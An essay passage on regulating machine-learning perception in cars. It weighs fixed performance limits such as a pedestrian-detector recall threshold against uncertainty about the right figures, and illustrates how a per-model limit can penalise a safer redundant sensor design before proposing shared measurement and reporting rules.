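One argument for fixed limits is that they are fair and clear. If every manufacturer must meet the same figure on the same test, buyers can compare products and developers know when they have finished. A limit also protects assessors from commercial pressure, because it is easier to reject a product for a measured recall of 93% against a limit of 95% than to reject a long argument that it is safe enough. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation even describes safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

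Mutual recognition strengthens the argument for shared limits, because under the 1958 agreement a car approved by the most lenient authority can go on sale in every member country that applies the regulation. Shared limits would leave less room for authorities to differ in strictness. Small authorities might benefit most, since they may not have specialists who can judge a safety case for a neural network.

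One objection is that nobody yet knows what the figures should be. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the effect of a particular weakness on system safety may be impossible to determine, so experts must set thresholds by judgement. Writing such a figure into law would give it more authority than the evidence supports, and it could remain there long after the technology had changed. Similarly, NHTSA no longer attaches fixed conditions to its exemptions because it found them impractical for systems that keep developing.

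A limit on the model can also favour the less safe vehicle. Suppose that the rules require every pedestrian detector to have a recall of at least 97%. One car has a single detector that misses 1% of pedestrians, so it passes. Another has a camera and a lidar that each miss 5%, and it brakes if either reports a person. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, both miss the same pedestrian in

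0.5% + (4.5%)² ≈ 0.7%

of cases. The second car misses fewer pedestrians but fails the test twice. (It may also brake more often for no reason, which the limit ignores as well.)

Testing the whole car avoids this problem, since the result includes the effect of every sensor. But a short test shows little about rare failures. A car that stops for a dummy pedestrian in 20 runs out of 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Manufacturers would also know the test in advance and could train their models on similar scenes.

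These objections are convincing against a single pass mark for all models, but much weaker against common rules for measuring and reporting. A regulator could require every manufacturer to publish the share of pedestrians its model misses at night within a set distance, with the number of independent recordings and a confidence interval, and still leave the acceptable rate to the safety case. After several years of comparable results, the regulator would have a better basis for choosing a limit.
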